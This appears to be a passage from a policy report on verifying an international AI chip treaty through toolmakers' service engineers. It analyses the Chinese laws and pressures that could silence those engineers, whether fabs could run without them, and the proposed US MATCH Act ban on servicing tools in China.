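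The host state could also promise to admit only service companies that agree to report. ASML would then have to report in order to work in Chinese fabs, even if the Dutch government did not support the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision for a party with a plant on a non-party's territory. The party must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, and if it fails, it must show that it tried. A chip treaty could require the same effort from a party whose fabs depend on a non-party's engineers.

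A side agreement would be more reliable. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for TSMC's fabs. The Netherlands could make a similar agreement covering ASML's records and engineers without taking on the rest of an AI treaty.

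### A narrow duty or a broad one

The simplest duty would cover only each tool's location and status. A broad one would cover anything that suggested forbidden production.

| | Narrow duty | Broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | Tools that are missing, moved or at undeclared addresses | Also hidden production lines, other makers' tools and suspicious upgrades |
| Risk to the engineer | Fairly low, because every visit produces the same kind of report | High, because the report is an accusation that few people could have made |
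| Chance of acceptance | Fair, if the parties already accept a tool register | Poor, because it makes every visitor an inspector |

If a state moved three scanners from a declared fab to a hidden one, either duty would expose the loss at the next service visit. If it built an undeclared line of Chinese tools inside a declared fab, only the broad duty would require an engineer who saw the line to report it. Neither duty would help much if a fab switched from making phone processors to making AI chips on the same scanners. The broad duty therefore adds less than its wording suggests. It would also give engineers good reason either to report everything or to avoid looking, because they could go to prison for failing to report a suspicion.

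A better combination is a narrow duty with a right to interview engineers when the reports don't match, plus protection for anyone who volunteers more. The central clause could be short:

> Each Party shall require every company that services a listed tool to report the tool's serial number, location and status after each visit. The verifier may interview any person who has worked on the tool to resolve a discrepancy. No Party shall punish a person, or allow others to do so, for making such a report, answering the verifier truthfully or volunteering information about a suspected violation.

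Starting narrow also fits the history of arms control. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But some weak starts were dangerous. The IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites, and states strengthened it only after Iraq had come close to a bomb using secret sites.

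Home states could try out the reporting before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls on chips to test methods that a later AI agreement might need, and export controls on tools could be used the same way. The Netherlands could make a location report after each service visit a condition of ASML's licences. A year of reports would show how often they contained mistakes and how many customers objected. This would be a harsher test than a treaty in one respect, because Chinese fabs would be subject to a duty that their own government had never accepted.

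## How could a host state silence or punish engineers?

If the Netherlands made ASML report on Chinese fabs before China agreed, the engineers who gathered the information could be breaking several Chinese laws. China is the best-documented example because it publishes these laws and keeps adding to them, but other host states protect secrets too. The United States made economic espionage a crime in 1996. In August 2025, prosecutors in Taiwan charged a former employee of Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary under the National Security Act with obtaining secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

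### When a serial number becomes a secret

Suppose an ASML engineer repairing a scanner in Shanghai writes down its serial number, notices an empty bay where another scanner used to stand, and tells a verifier about both. China has not joined any treaty that allows this.

The engineer may be unable to tell whether the serial number or the empty bay is secret. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified by a legal procedure, and this can include matters of science and technology. A serial number alone probably doesn't qualify, but a hidden chip programme easily could, and the empty bay might be evidence of one.

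*China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that Article 17 lets senior authorities delegate classification to lower-level organisations in special circumstances, such as when time is short. Article 64 also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. The law doesn't define them clearly, and WilmerHale worries that officials could stretch the term to cover ordinary business research. Geopolitechs is less worried, and argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the revision was not meant to make life harder for foreign companies.

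China could prosecute an engineer for reporting an empty bay without showing that it was a state secret. Article 111 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress 2020) punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" to an overseas organisation. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000) defines intelligence as non-public matters that involve the nation's security and interests. Courts can convict someone over an item with no secrecy marking if the person should have known that it involved those interests or national security. Training engineers for treaty work would increase the risk of conviction, because an engineer who has learned why verifiers care about empty bays can hardly plead ignorance.

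The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison. Minor cases can be punished less, especially serious ones carry ten years to life, and the most extreme can carry the death penalty. If the parties dispute whether something is a state secret, the state's own secrecy officials decide.

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing any data "related to national security or interests" to an overseas institution, even one that isn't a spy agency. An international verifier could be such an institution. Article 16 requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it, so a colleague who saw an engineer copying down serial numbers might feel bound to call the authorities. State security officers can then summon the engineer for up to 24 hours of questioning in complex cases, and under Article 32 the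 engineer may not refuse to answer.

Chinese officials can also punish espionage that falls short of a crime. Under Article 54, they can detain a person for up to 15 days and impose a fine, in most cases of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). They can order a foreigner to leave the country, and a deported foreigner may not return for ten years.

### Data that stays in China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals in China to get official approval before giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies, according to the translation on the Cyber Policy Portal. Earlier drafts covered only data that a foreign authority had requested. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, noted that the final version also covers data handed over voluntarily. A violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according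 to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

Article 36 would affect a tool's logs more than an engineer's memory. ASML's Shanghai subsidiary couldn't safely send a Dutch export-control official a log stored in China, but the article doesn't obviously cover what an engineer remembers seeing. It also may not cover giving data to an international verifier, since a treaty body is not clearly a law-enforcement authority, while a Dutch official investigating a breach of export controls is more likely to count as one. Sending reports through the home government, as the chemical weapons rules do in the United States, could therefore create a legal problem that reporting directly to the treaty body would avoid.

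### Turning the engineer around

China could also use an engineer to mislead the verifier. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (National People's Congress 2017) requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. An intelligence officer could therefore ask a Chinese engineer what the verifier wanted to know, or tell them to leave the empty bay out of the service report. The engineer couldn't lawfully warn ASML. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

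The Counterespionage Law also offers leniency to people who turn themselves in, and rewards those who then give significant help. An engineer who became frightened after speaking to a verifier would have a good reason to confess. Verifiers should therefore assume that the host state may learn of any question they ask someone who still lives there.

### The rules against foreign jurisdiction

In 2020, China began building a system for resisting foreign sanctions and export controls. Its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) to deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. A Dutch duty to report doesn't restrict such trade, so these rules probably wouldn't apply to it.

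A Chinese government decree of 13 April 2026 goes further. Article 6, as published by Xinhua in *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets officials identify a foreign measure as improper after considering international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and the harm to China. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help others do so, although Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission. The Netherlands could argue that it is closely connected to a machine ASML built and exported, but Chinese officials would judge that argument. If they rejected it, ASML's Shanghai subsidiary would need their permission to pass on a serial number under the Dutch rule.

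Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* says China can put foreign companies and individuals that promote or take part in an improper foreign measure on a "Malicious Entity List". China can then refuse them visas, cancel their right to work or freeze their assets in China. A fab could sue for losses caused by an engineer's reporting. Anyone who violates an order not to comply with the foreign measure may face restrictions on leaving China.

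Such lawsuits are a real possibility. A 2024 claim under an earlier law, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million), according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Mondaq's *The State Council issued the Provisions on the Implementation* reports that provisions issued in March 2025 to implement that law also allow officials to restrict data transfers and exit from the country.

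Another decree, on supply chains, was issued six days before the one on foreign jurisdiction. It lets officials act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information in breach of Chinese law (Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers*, 2026). The law firm GvW (2026) points out that this requires a separate violation, but that broad espionage and secrecy laws make one easy to find. For an engineer, the decree mainly increases the number of departments that might investigate.

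### A Dutch visitor and a Chinese employee

Much of this law applies to everyone in China, but a Chinese engineer has fewer ways out.

| | Dutch engineer on a two-week visit | Chinese engineer employed by ASML in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer questions in an espionage investigation | Yes | Yes |
| Must help the intelligence services | Not as an individual | Yes |
| When officials can stop them leaving | If they suspect espionage | Also if they think the engineer may harm national interests abroad |
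| Whether Chinese criminal law covers what they say abroad | Only for serious offences that are also crimes there | Yes |
| Whether China can expel them | Yes | No |

The exit rule matters most for interviews. Under Article 33 of the Counterespionage Law, the state security ministry can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving because of what that person might do abroad, even if it doesn't suspect them of having done anything yet. An invitation to an interview in Veldhoven could be grounds for a ban.

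Under China's State Secrets Law, people with access to classified information need approval to travel overseas, and the requirement can continue after they leave the job or retire, according to WilmerHale. A fab that wanted to keep an engineer in the country might therefore try to add them to its list of people with such access. *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (China Justice Observer, 2024) reports that rules adopted in June 2024 added detail on how to manage these people before, during and after their posts.

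Expulsion is a serious penalty for a Dutch specialist who works mostly in China, but the specialist can still talk after going home. A Chinese engineer who refuses to cooperate with state security has to keep living under its authority, probably with relatives nearby.

### Bühler, Xerox and Astellas

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman for the Swiss company Crypto AG, which made encryption machines. Iranian officials suspected him of spying and held him for about nine months, releasing him after the company paid about $1 million. Crypto AG then dismissed him and tried to get the money back. In 2020 The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and weakened many of its machines, apparently without Bühler's knowledge.

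Iran correctly suspected Bühler's company, but it arrested Bühler, who was not involved. A host state that discovered a toolmaker's secret reporting might likewise arrest whichever engineer was in the country, even one who had never reported anything. A treaty that protected people only for making reports would not have helped Bühler, because he had made none.

The Xerox case shows why a host state might search an engineer's toolbox. Ray Zoppoth, a Xerox engineer, said that in the early 1960s the CIA asked the company to help it spy on the Soviet embassy in Washington. He said he helped design a small film camera that fitted inside the embassy's copier, and that the technician who serviced the machine changed the film on routine visits. The story rests largely on his recollection, but the method is plausible because the embassy couldn't easily keep the technician away if it wanted a working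 copier. A treaty should therefore forbid verifiers from asking an engineer to install or carry any device, so that honest engineers can at least point to the ban.

Foreign company staff in China face a more current risk. Police detained a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas in March 2023 and formally arrested him that October, according to Arab News' *China jails Japanese national for espionage* (2025). He had been in custody for 28 months when, on 16 July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years for espionage. AP found that the authorities had released no details of the case, and Pharma Japan (2025) reported that he chose not to appeal.

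He wasn't a service engineer, and without details of the charge, outsiders can't tell how closely his conduct resembled what a verifier would want an engineer to do. Such arrests are also uncommon. Chinese police have detained 17 Japanese citizens on espionage charges since 2014, according to USALI's *This Week in Asian Law*, while roughly 100,000 Japanese citizens live in the country. But an engineer who sent regular reports to a foreign body would run a much higher risk than the average resident, and Tokyo Electron might struggle to find volunteers whatever the actual risk.

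### Quieter methods

Arresting an engineer attracts attention. A host state could often get the same result by controlling what engineers see and whether they can travel.

Escorts are the easiest method for a host state to explain away. Chipmakers already restrict visitors to protect trade secrets, as Intel did in its 2003 agreement with Cascade, so a verifier would learn nothing from the presence of an escort. The engineer could still read the serial number on the scanner under repair, but would have less chance to look at nearby machines or talk to the fab's staff.

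Screens are also ordinary, and Chinese law encourages them at sensitive sites. Article 19 of the Counterespionage Law directs "key entities vulnerable to espionage" to use measures such as isolation and closed-off management. An engineer would notice a new partition around bays that used to be open, but if service reports list only a tool's serial number, location and status, the verifier would hear about it only if somebody asked. During interviews, the verifier could ask about changes in access, and should take a new screen more seriously if tools have also gone missing.

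Confiscating a device is harder to hide from the toolmaker, since an engineer who loses a laptop will soon need another. State security officers need a senior official's approval to examine electronic equipment, and they can seize it if they find a danger to national security that the owner won't or can't remove. A fab can collect phones at the entrance. If somebody copies a laptop's files and returns it an hour later, the engineer and the verifier may never find out that the files were copied, so engineers shouldn't carry the verifier's questions or other people's reports.

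The state could also shut out foreign engineers by classifying the equipment. BTW Media's *China revises law on state secrets for data security and restrictions* reports that equipment that handles state secrets must be repaired by internal technicians. If officials applied this rule to a scanner's control computers, the toolmaker would notice that the customer had stopped requesting service but might not learn why.

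Visa refusals leave a record that the toolmaker can show the verifier. In the earlier example, 12 visiting engineers checked 1,000 scanners a year, up to 90 each. Refusing visas to three of them would leave up to 270 scanners unchecked. Delays are harder to object to. Holding up one visa for eight weeks would prevent only 16 checks and look like ordinary bureaucracy. But if Tokyo Electron's engineers regularly waited eight weeks while its sales staff waited one, the verifier would have good grounds to complain.

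A traveller under an exit ban finds out at the border, but the verifier may learn only that somebody has cancelled an interview. In July 2025 China stopped a Chinese-born, US-based employee of the bank Wells Fargo from leaving, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by USALI. The case made staff at other companies worry about travelling to China, so a single ban can also silence people the state never approached.

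The least visible method is a private warning. If an officer visits an engineer's parents and mentions their child's job, there may be no document, missed flight or other evidence to report. The verifier might eventually notice that one group of engineers never reported anything unusual, but it would expect the same from engineers at fabs that comply with the treaty.

### Where the protections fail

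Treaty immunity would work better against some of these laws than others. The 2021 blocking rules don't apply to foreign measures provided for in treaties that China has joined, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires Chinese officials to handle data requests in line with such treaties. The Counterespionage Law has no similar exception. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people for providing information only if they do so "illegally", so China could solve much of the problem by passing a statute that made the treaty's reports legal. The State Secrets Law would help, since it requires the lawful disclosure of anything that must be disclosed under Chinese laws and regulations.

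Even a well-drafted immunity statute wouldn't stop officials from charging an engineer with something unrelated, such as tax evasion. Other treaty parties could protest, but they would have to show that the engineer's reporting was the real reason for the charge. Immunity also wouldn't stop the state from refusing the engineer's next visa.

If reports come only from the company, the fab has less reason to blame the engineer who repaired the machine. ASML could send every report from its headquarters in Veldhoven without naming any engineers, though the fab could still look up who had visited.

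ASML also has managers and offices in mainland China. Under the Counterespionage Law, a company that commits espionage short of a crime usually faces a fine of no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small for ASML. But officials can also punish the managers directly responsible and recommend that another department revoke the company's licences. Company-only reporting could therefore shift the danger from the engineer to a manager in Shanghai who never saw that the tool was missing. Having each tool send its location automatically would put fewer people at risk, if the fab allowed the connection.

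The Dutch engineer is safest if interviewed after the posting ends. According to the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Chinese criminal law applies to every Chinese citizen abroad, but it applies to foreigners abroad only for serious offences against China or its citizens, and not for conduct that is legal where it takes place. Talking to a treaty verifier in Eindhoven would presumably be legal there. But prosecutors could argue that the offence began when the engineer gathered the information in Shanghai, so returning to China would be risky. A verifier should probably start with engineers who are retiring or moving to another region, since they have less to lose.

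Waiting does little to protect an engineer who lives in China, but ASML could transfer that person and their family to Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, before the interview. If ASML transferred only the people the verifier wanted to question, the transfers would identify them, and the state could stop them at the airport.

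## Could a host state run its fabs without the toolmakers' engineers?

A host state that distrusts foreign engineers could stop admitting them. It would then have no need to silence them, but it would have to keep its tools running without their help. Chinese fabs gained some experience of this in October 2022, when the United States made many of the engineers leave.

### What happened at YMTC

YMTC, in Wuhan, is China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores files in phones and computers. Within days of the new US rule on American personnel, The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting the tools they had installed at YMTC, halted new installations and begun withdrawing staff based there. In December the US government put YMTC on its Entity List, which cut the company off from most American parts.

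The South China Morning Post reported in January 2023 that YMTC planned to lay off about a tenth of its staff and that its second plant would be late. TrendForce had already forecast that the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that YMTC had raised billions of dollars in new capital because replacing American equipment had cost more than it expected.

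But YMTC stayed in the market. The research firm TechInsights took apart drives on sale in 2023 and early 2025 and found increasingly advanced YMTC chips in them. By 2025, the company accounted for roughly a tenth of the world's flash shipments, according to outside estimates. That September, it set up a new company for a third phase of its Wuhan site.

There is fairly good evidence that YMTC's expansion slowed and then recovered, but it is much harder to say how much of the slowdown was due to the missing engineers. YMTC lost American parts and new tools at almost the same time, and flash prices were collapsing, so rivals such as Micron and Kioxia were cutting output as well. State investors then helped pay for the recovery. YMTC doesn't publish its yield, and finding one of its chips on sale shows that it could make the chip, but not how many wafers it had to throw away.

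A newer fab did much worse. In late October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a start-up making memory chips, on the Entity List. American toolmakers' staff left within days, and early in 2019 the Financial Times reported that the fab would stop production in March. Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, so the engineers' departure was again only part of the cause. A fab that is installing and tuning its first tools probably needs their makers far more than one that has been running for years. A state building an undeclared fab would start from Jinhua's position, though it could bring in experienced staff from its other fabs.

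Neither case is a good test for lithography, because Dutch and Japanese engineers didn't have to leave YMTC in 2022. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair in China in April 2026. The 2022 withdrawal is therefore decent evidence that a mature fab can keep etch tools running without their makers, but very weak evidence that it can do the same with scanners.

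### Who would do the work instead

The fab's own technicians are the obvious replacements, since they already do part of the maintenance. They can learn to clean a chamber or change a pump by doing it often. Rare faults are harder to learn to fix, because the toolmaker's specialists have seen them in other customers' fabs and the technicians haven't.

Sources disagree about how much work that leaves for the toolmaker. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff stationed full time in fabs, where they calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance that the fab couldn't operate without. It reports that some experts expect all the advanced tools to be inoperable within a year if these staff leave. The American Enterprise Institute gives a less dramatic figure of one specialised service about every six months. The one-year forecast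 may be right for scanners, but TrendForce's forecast for YMTC is a reason for caution. People who make such predictions tend to assume that the fab will keep working the old way after the engineers leave.

Former toolmaker staff, such as those behind the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, could fill some of the gap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the team had reverse engineered ASML's machines. The government offered large signing bonuses to attract specialists from abroad, and some recruits worked under false names. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates practised taking lithography components apart and reassembling them. The prototype could already generate EUV light. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

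Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and no outsider has inspected the machine. If the report is right, it suggests that China can find people who understand ASML's hardest technology. Keeping an existing immersion scanner running should be easier than building an EUV machine from scratch. But these specialists are scarce, so a state that needed them in a secret fab would have to take them off the EUV project or out of its declared fabs, where colleagues might notice they were gone.

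Third-party maintenance works best on old, common tools, for which spare parts and experienced people are easy to find. An independent firm can refurbish a 20-year-old etch tool without its maker's help. Servicing a recent immersion scanner also takes proprietary software, test equipment and access to settings that ASML may not share. A repair firm with close ties to the host state is a risk for the verifier, since its engineers will know the tool's condition but probably won't report it.

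### Spare parts and second-hand tools

Even skilled technicians need parts. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) lists components that American lawmakers suspect China can't easily replace. For lithography machines, the list includes optics, lasers and deep-ultraviolet light sources. For other tools, it includes electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by electric charge, and radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma in an etch tool.

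Fabs can stockpile some of these components if they have warning. The same text would let the US Commerce Secretary delay the controls by up to 60 days, but only after weighing the risk of further stockpiling. Stockpiles eventually run out, and some components wear out faster than others, so a fab might have plenty of pumps and still have to stop because it lacks one lens module.

Copying is slower and can go wrong. In October 2025 The National Interest carried a story that Chinese technicians had taken apart an ASML DUV machine to study it, failed to put it back together and called ASML for help. ASML's staff then supposedly discovered what had happened. Nobody has confirmed the story, and it seems a little too convenient to be true. If true, it would be an example of service engineers learning something that no shipping record could reveal.

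A fab can use second-hand tools for parts as well as for production. The supply is smaller than it was. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix were storing old machines instead of selling them, for fear of angering Washington. A fab can also strip its own machines for parts, and this could keep most of them running for a surprisingly long time. To take invented numbers, suppose that each year a fifth of a fab's working scanners develop a fault that needs an unobtainable part. If every such fault puts a scanner out of use for good, a third of the scanners are left after five years. But if each dead scanner provides the parts to fix the next three faults, the fab loses only one scanner for every four faults. That is 5 percent a year, which leaves 77 percent after five years. A real fab would eventually be unable to make some repairs this way, because all its dead machines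 would be missing the same part.

### Chinese-made tools

A fab that buys Chinese tools doesn't need foreign engineers to service them. McGuire put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14 percent in 2023. Press reports in January 2026 put it at 35 percent for 2025, but they may have measured it differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half of any new capacity, with some leeway for advanced lines. These figures cover new purchases, and imported tools probably still make up most of the equipment already in Chinese fabs.

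Individual tools also differ widely from the average. Chinese firms have done best in cleaning, stripping off photoresist, and some kinds of etching and deposition. They are much weaker in inspection, and weakest in lithography, where ASML ships about 90 percent of the world's immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Citing a Korean newspaper, van Gerven reported that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE has advertised an immersion scanner that can supposedly make 10-nanometre chips, and that SMEE says customers are already buying it. The report gave no specifications. SMIC has also been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips.

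A host state that excluded foreign engineers today could probably replace them for cleaning and much of its etching, though it would lose some yield. It would struggle most with scanners, the tools a verifier most wants to track.

### Running a tool and upgrading it

Maintaining a scanner's original performance is easier than improving it. An upgrade may need new optics, a faster wafer stage or software that only ASML can write. Without upgrades, a fab falls behind its competitors even if every machine still works.

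A state that only wants to make 7-nanometre AI chips may not care much about this, because SMIC already makes them on the immersion machines it has. Chinese engineers have reportedly been writing their own software where SMIC needs something better, for example to align repeated exposures of the same layer. Excluding the toolmakers' engineers would therefore hurt a state's long-term plans to catch up with TSMC more than its ability to cheat on a chip treaty over the next two or three years.

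### The MATCH Act

The United States may soon test this on scanners. On 2 April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would push the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools for China, including controls on servicing tools already there. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on their companies.

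The first version of the MATCH Act that the U.S. Congress considered told American officials to seek "a licensing policy of denial" for servicing at certain Chinese fabs. These included every fab run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC, according to a summary from the sponsor's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The approved version was less strict on one kind of etch tool but kept the limits on immersion lithography and the five companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

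Baumgartner's June text, which he offered as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, is the most detailed on servicing:

- Servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates and training, "whether in-person or remote".
- Any servicing at a "key" Chinese fab would need a licence, as would servicing a listed tool anywhere in China. Existing fabs that foreign companies own and run there would be exempt.
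- The rules could reach any foreign tool with more than zero percent controlled American content. ASML gets its light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer, so its scanners would presumably qualify.
- Allies would have 240 days to adopt similar rules, and the law would expire after five years.

The bill is less clear about how officials should decide on service licences. The operative clause only requires a licence. A later clause requires officials to certify to Congress that they judge servicing applications by "the same standard" as exports, which is a presumption of denial. A lawyer for ASML would rely on the first clause, and the bill's sponsors would rely on the second.

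The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. In July the Senate's leaders planned to include it in a package of amendments, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a republished news article. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the act to the final bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

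Faisal also reported, on a small news site, that negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than be banned from doing so. Three days later, Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still wrote that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers. Both may be describing the same text, since a licence that officials nearly always refuse is close to a ban.

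Congress had not passed the bill as of 8 December 2026. That day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if lawmakers couldn't amend it in time.

### Objections from The Hague, Brussels and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". The minister also said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The government's first aim was to get the bill out of the defence package, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to Qatar to lobby in Washington in the second week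 of December.

ASML also has a financial stake in China, which accounts for about a fifth of its revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, and JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, emphasized this dispute. It accused Washington of using a domestic law to dictate policy to sovereign states, and pointed to China's new rules against foreign extraterritorial measures.

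None of these objections concerns verification. But a treaty that relied on toolmakers' engineers would need the Dutch government's willing help, and a fight over the MATCH Act makes that help harder to ask for.

### What a service ban would do to verification

A service ban slows a fab by withdrawing the toolmaker's engineers, who could otherwise have reported on it. Under Baumgartner's definition, the ban would also cover remote diagnosis, so the toolmaker could lose its data link as well as its visits. It would then know little about a scanner beyond the delivery location.

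Once a fab starts stripping scanners for parts, a tool register becomes much harder to keep, even after the ban ends. A state could explain a missing scanner by showing inspectors a frame with its serial number and claiming that the rest had gone into other machines. The claim might well be true, because the ban would have forced honest fabs to strip scanners too. The verifier would need serial numbers for the main modules as well as for the whole machine, and an engineer who knew which modules belonged where.

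A ban would also give the state a workforce that could run a secret fab. Few local technicians learn to do the difficult repairs while ASML's engineers do them. After five years without ASML, the technicians who had kept scanners running would know how, and the verifier could no longer assume that hidden scanners would soon break down.

Licences with a reporting condition could avoid these effects if officials approved routine maintenance and refused only the upgrades that would help the fab make better chips. The softened version of the MATCH Act might allow this. A firm presumption of denial would prevent it, because companies stop applying when they expect to be refused.

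### The case for the ban

Supporters of a ban can make the strong reply that no treaty exists. The engineers who keep scanners running today report to no international verifier. A ban would therefore slow China's production now, and nobody is collecting the evidence that would be lost.

The American Enterprise Institute argues that China's immersion machines could run indefinitely with ASML's help, which would weaken every restriction on selling new ones. The institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, thinks that tighter export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

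If that is right, a ban might limit AI chips more than a treaty would. A ban doesn't depend on China's consent, or on an engineer being brave enough to speak. It could also give China a reason to negotiate, since renewed servicing could be offered in return for inspections.

Whether to ban servicing depends on how fast scanners fail without it, and there is no good public evidence on that. If most stop within a year, the ban is clearly the better choice, and a verifier would have few working scanners to monitor. If fabs can keep three-quarters of them running for five years, the United States will have given up its best sources for a modest delay, and the law will then expire. The case for the ban is also weaker if a chip treaty is likely soon. A sensible compromise would be to collect a full list of tools, with their modules and locations, during the last round of service visits before any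 ban took effect.

### Would a duty to report drive the engineers out?

A host state could run its fabs without the toolmakers' engineers, but an honest one would have little reason to. If it has joined the treaty and declared its tools, the verifier learns almost nothing new from a monthly report of serial numbers and locations. Excluding ASML's engineers would reduce the state's output and draw suspicion. A broader reporting duty would be more likely to lead the state to exclude them.

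Supervision of its Cray helped push India towards building its own computers, and China is already moving towards its own chip tools for other reasons. The 2022 withdrawal showed Chinese fabs that they could lose foreign service within a week, and the MATCH Act is another warning. A duty to report would probably add only a little to this pressure. It might even slow the move to Chinese tools if the treaty promised reliable service in return, which American policy currently doesn't.

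The treaty could also make excluding the engineers less attractive. A fab that refused a toolmaker's engineers could lose its supply of parts from all the treaty parties and have to admit inspectors instead. It would still be free to use Chinese tools and engineers, but not to run ASML's scanners on ASML's parts while shutting out ASML's engineers.

### What the state loses and what it hides

Suppose a declared fab has 13 immersion scanners and the state secretly moves three to an undeclared fab. The next engineer to visit would report them missing, so the state stops admitting engineers. In the earlier example, each scanner supported at least 46,000 working AI dies a month. On that figure, the ten remaining scanners could make about 5.5 million dies a year with their makers' help, and the three hidden ones 1.7 million. Without help, all 13 make less:

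| Share of output lost without the engineers | Dies a year lost at the declared fab | Dies a year made at the secret fab |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 million | 1.5 million |
| 30% | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 60% | 3.3 million | 0.7 million |

Excluding the engineers would give the state more dies only if its secret fab made more than its declared fab lost. If L is the share of output that both fabs lose without the engineers, this happens when hidden scanners ÷ declared scanners > L ÷ (1 − L). With three hidden scanners and ten declared ones, the state would gain dies if L were below about 23 percent. If the one-year forecast for scanners is right, it would lose far more dies than it gained.

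A state might still accept the output it would lose without the engineers if a treaty capped the declared fab's AI chips well below what the fab could make. The lost output would mostly be phone processors and other permitted chips, so the state would lose money but no AI chips.

The secret fab already goes without the toolmakers' visits, so excluding their engineers does it no further harm. The state may even benefit from letting them keep visiting its declared fabs, because their help frees local technicians to work elsewhere and parts ordered for a declared scanner can go to a hidden one. A clever cheat would therefore buy its secret tools through a front company and keep admitting ASML's engineers to the declared fabs. The verifier might detect this only from the parts orders, if the state had declared ten scanners but was ordering enough spare parts for 13.

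### What a refusal would tell a verifier

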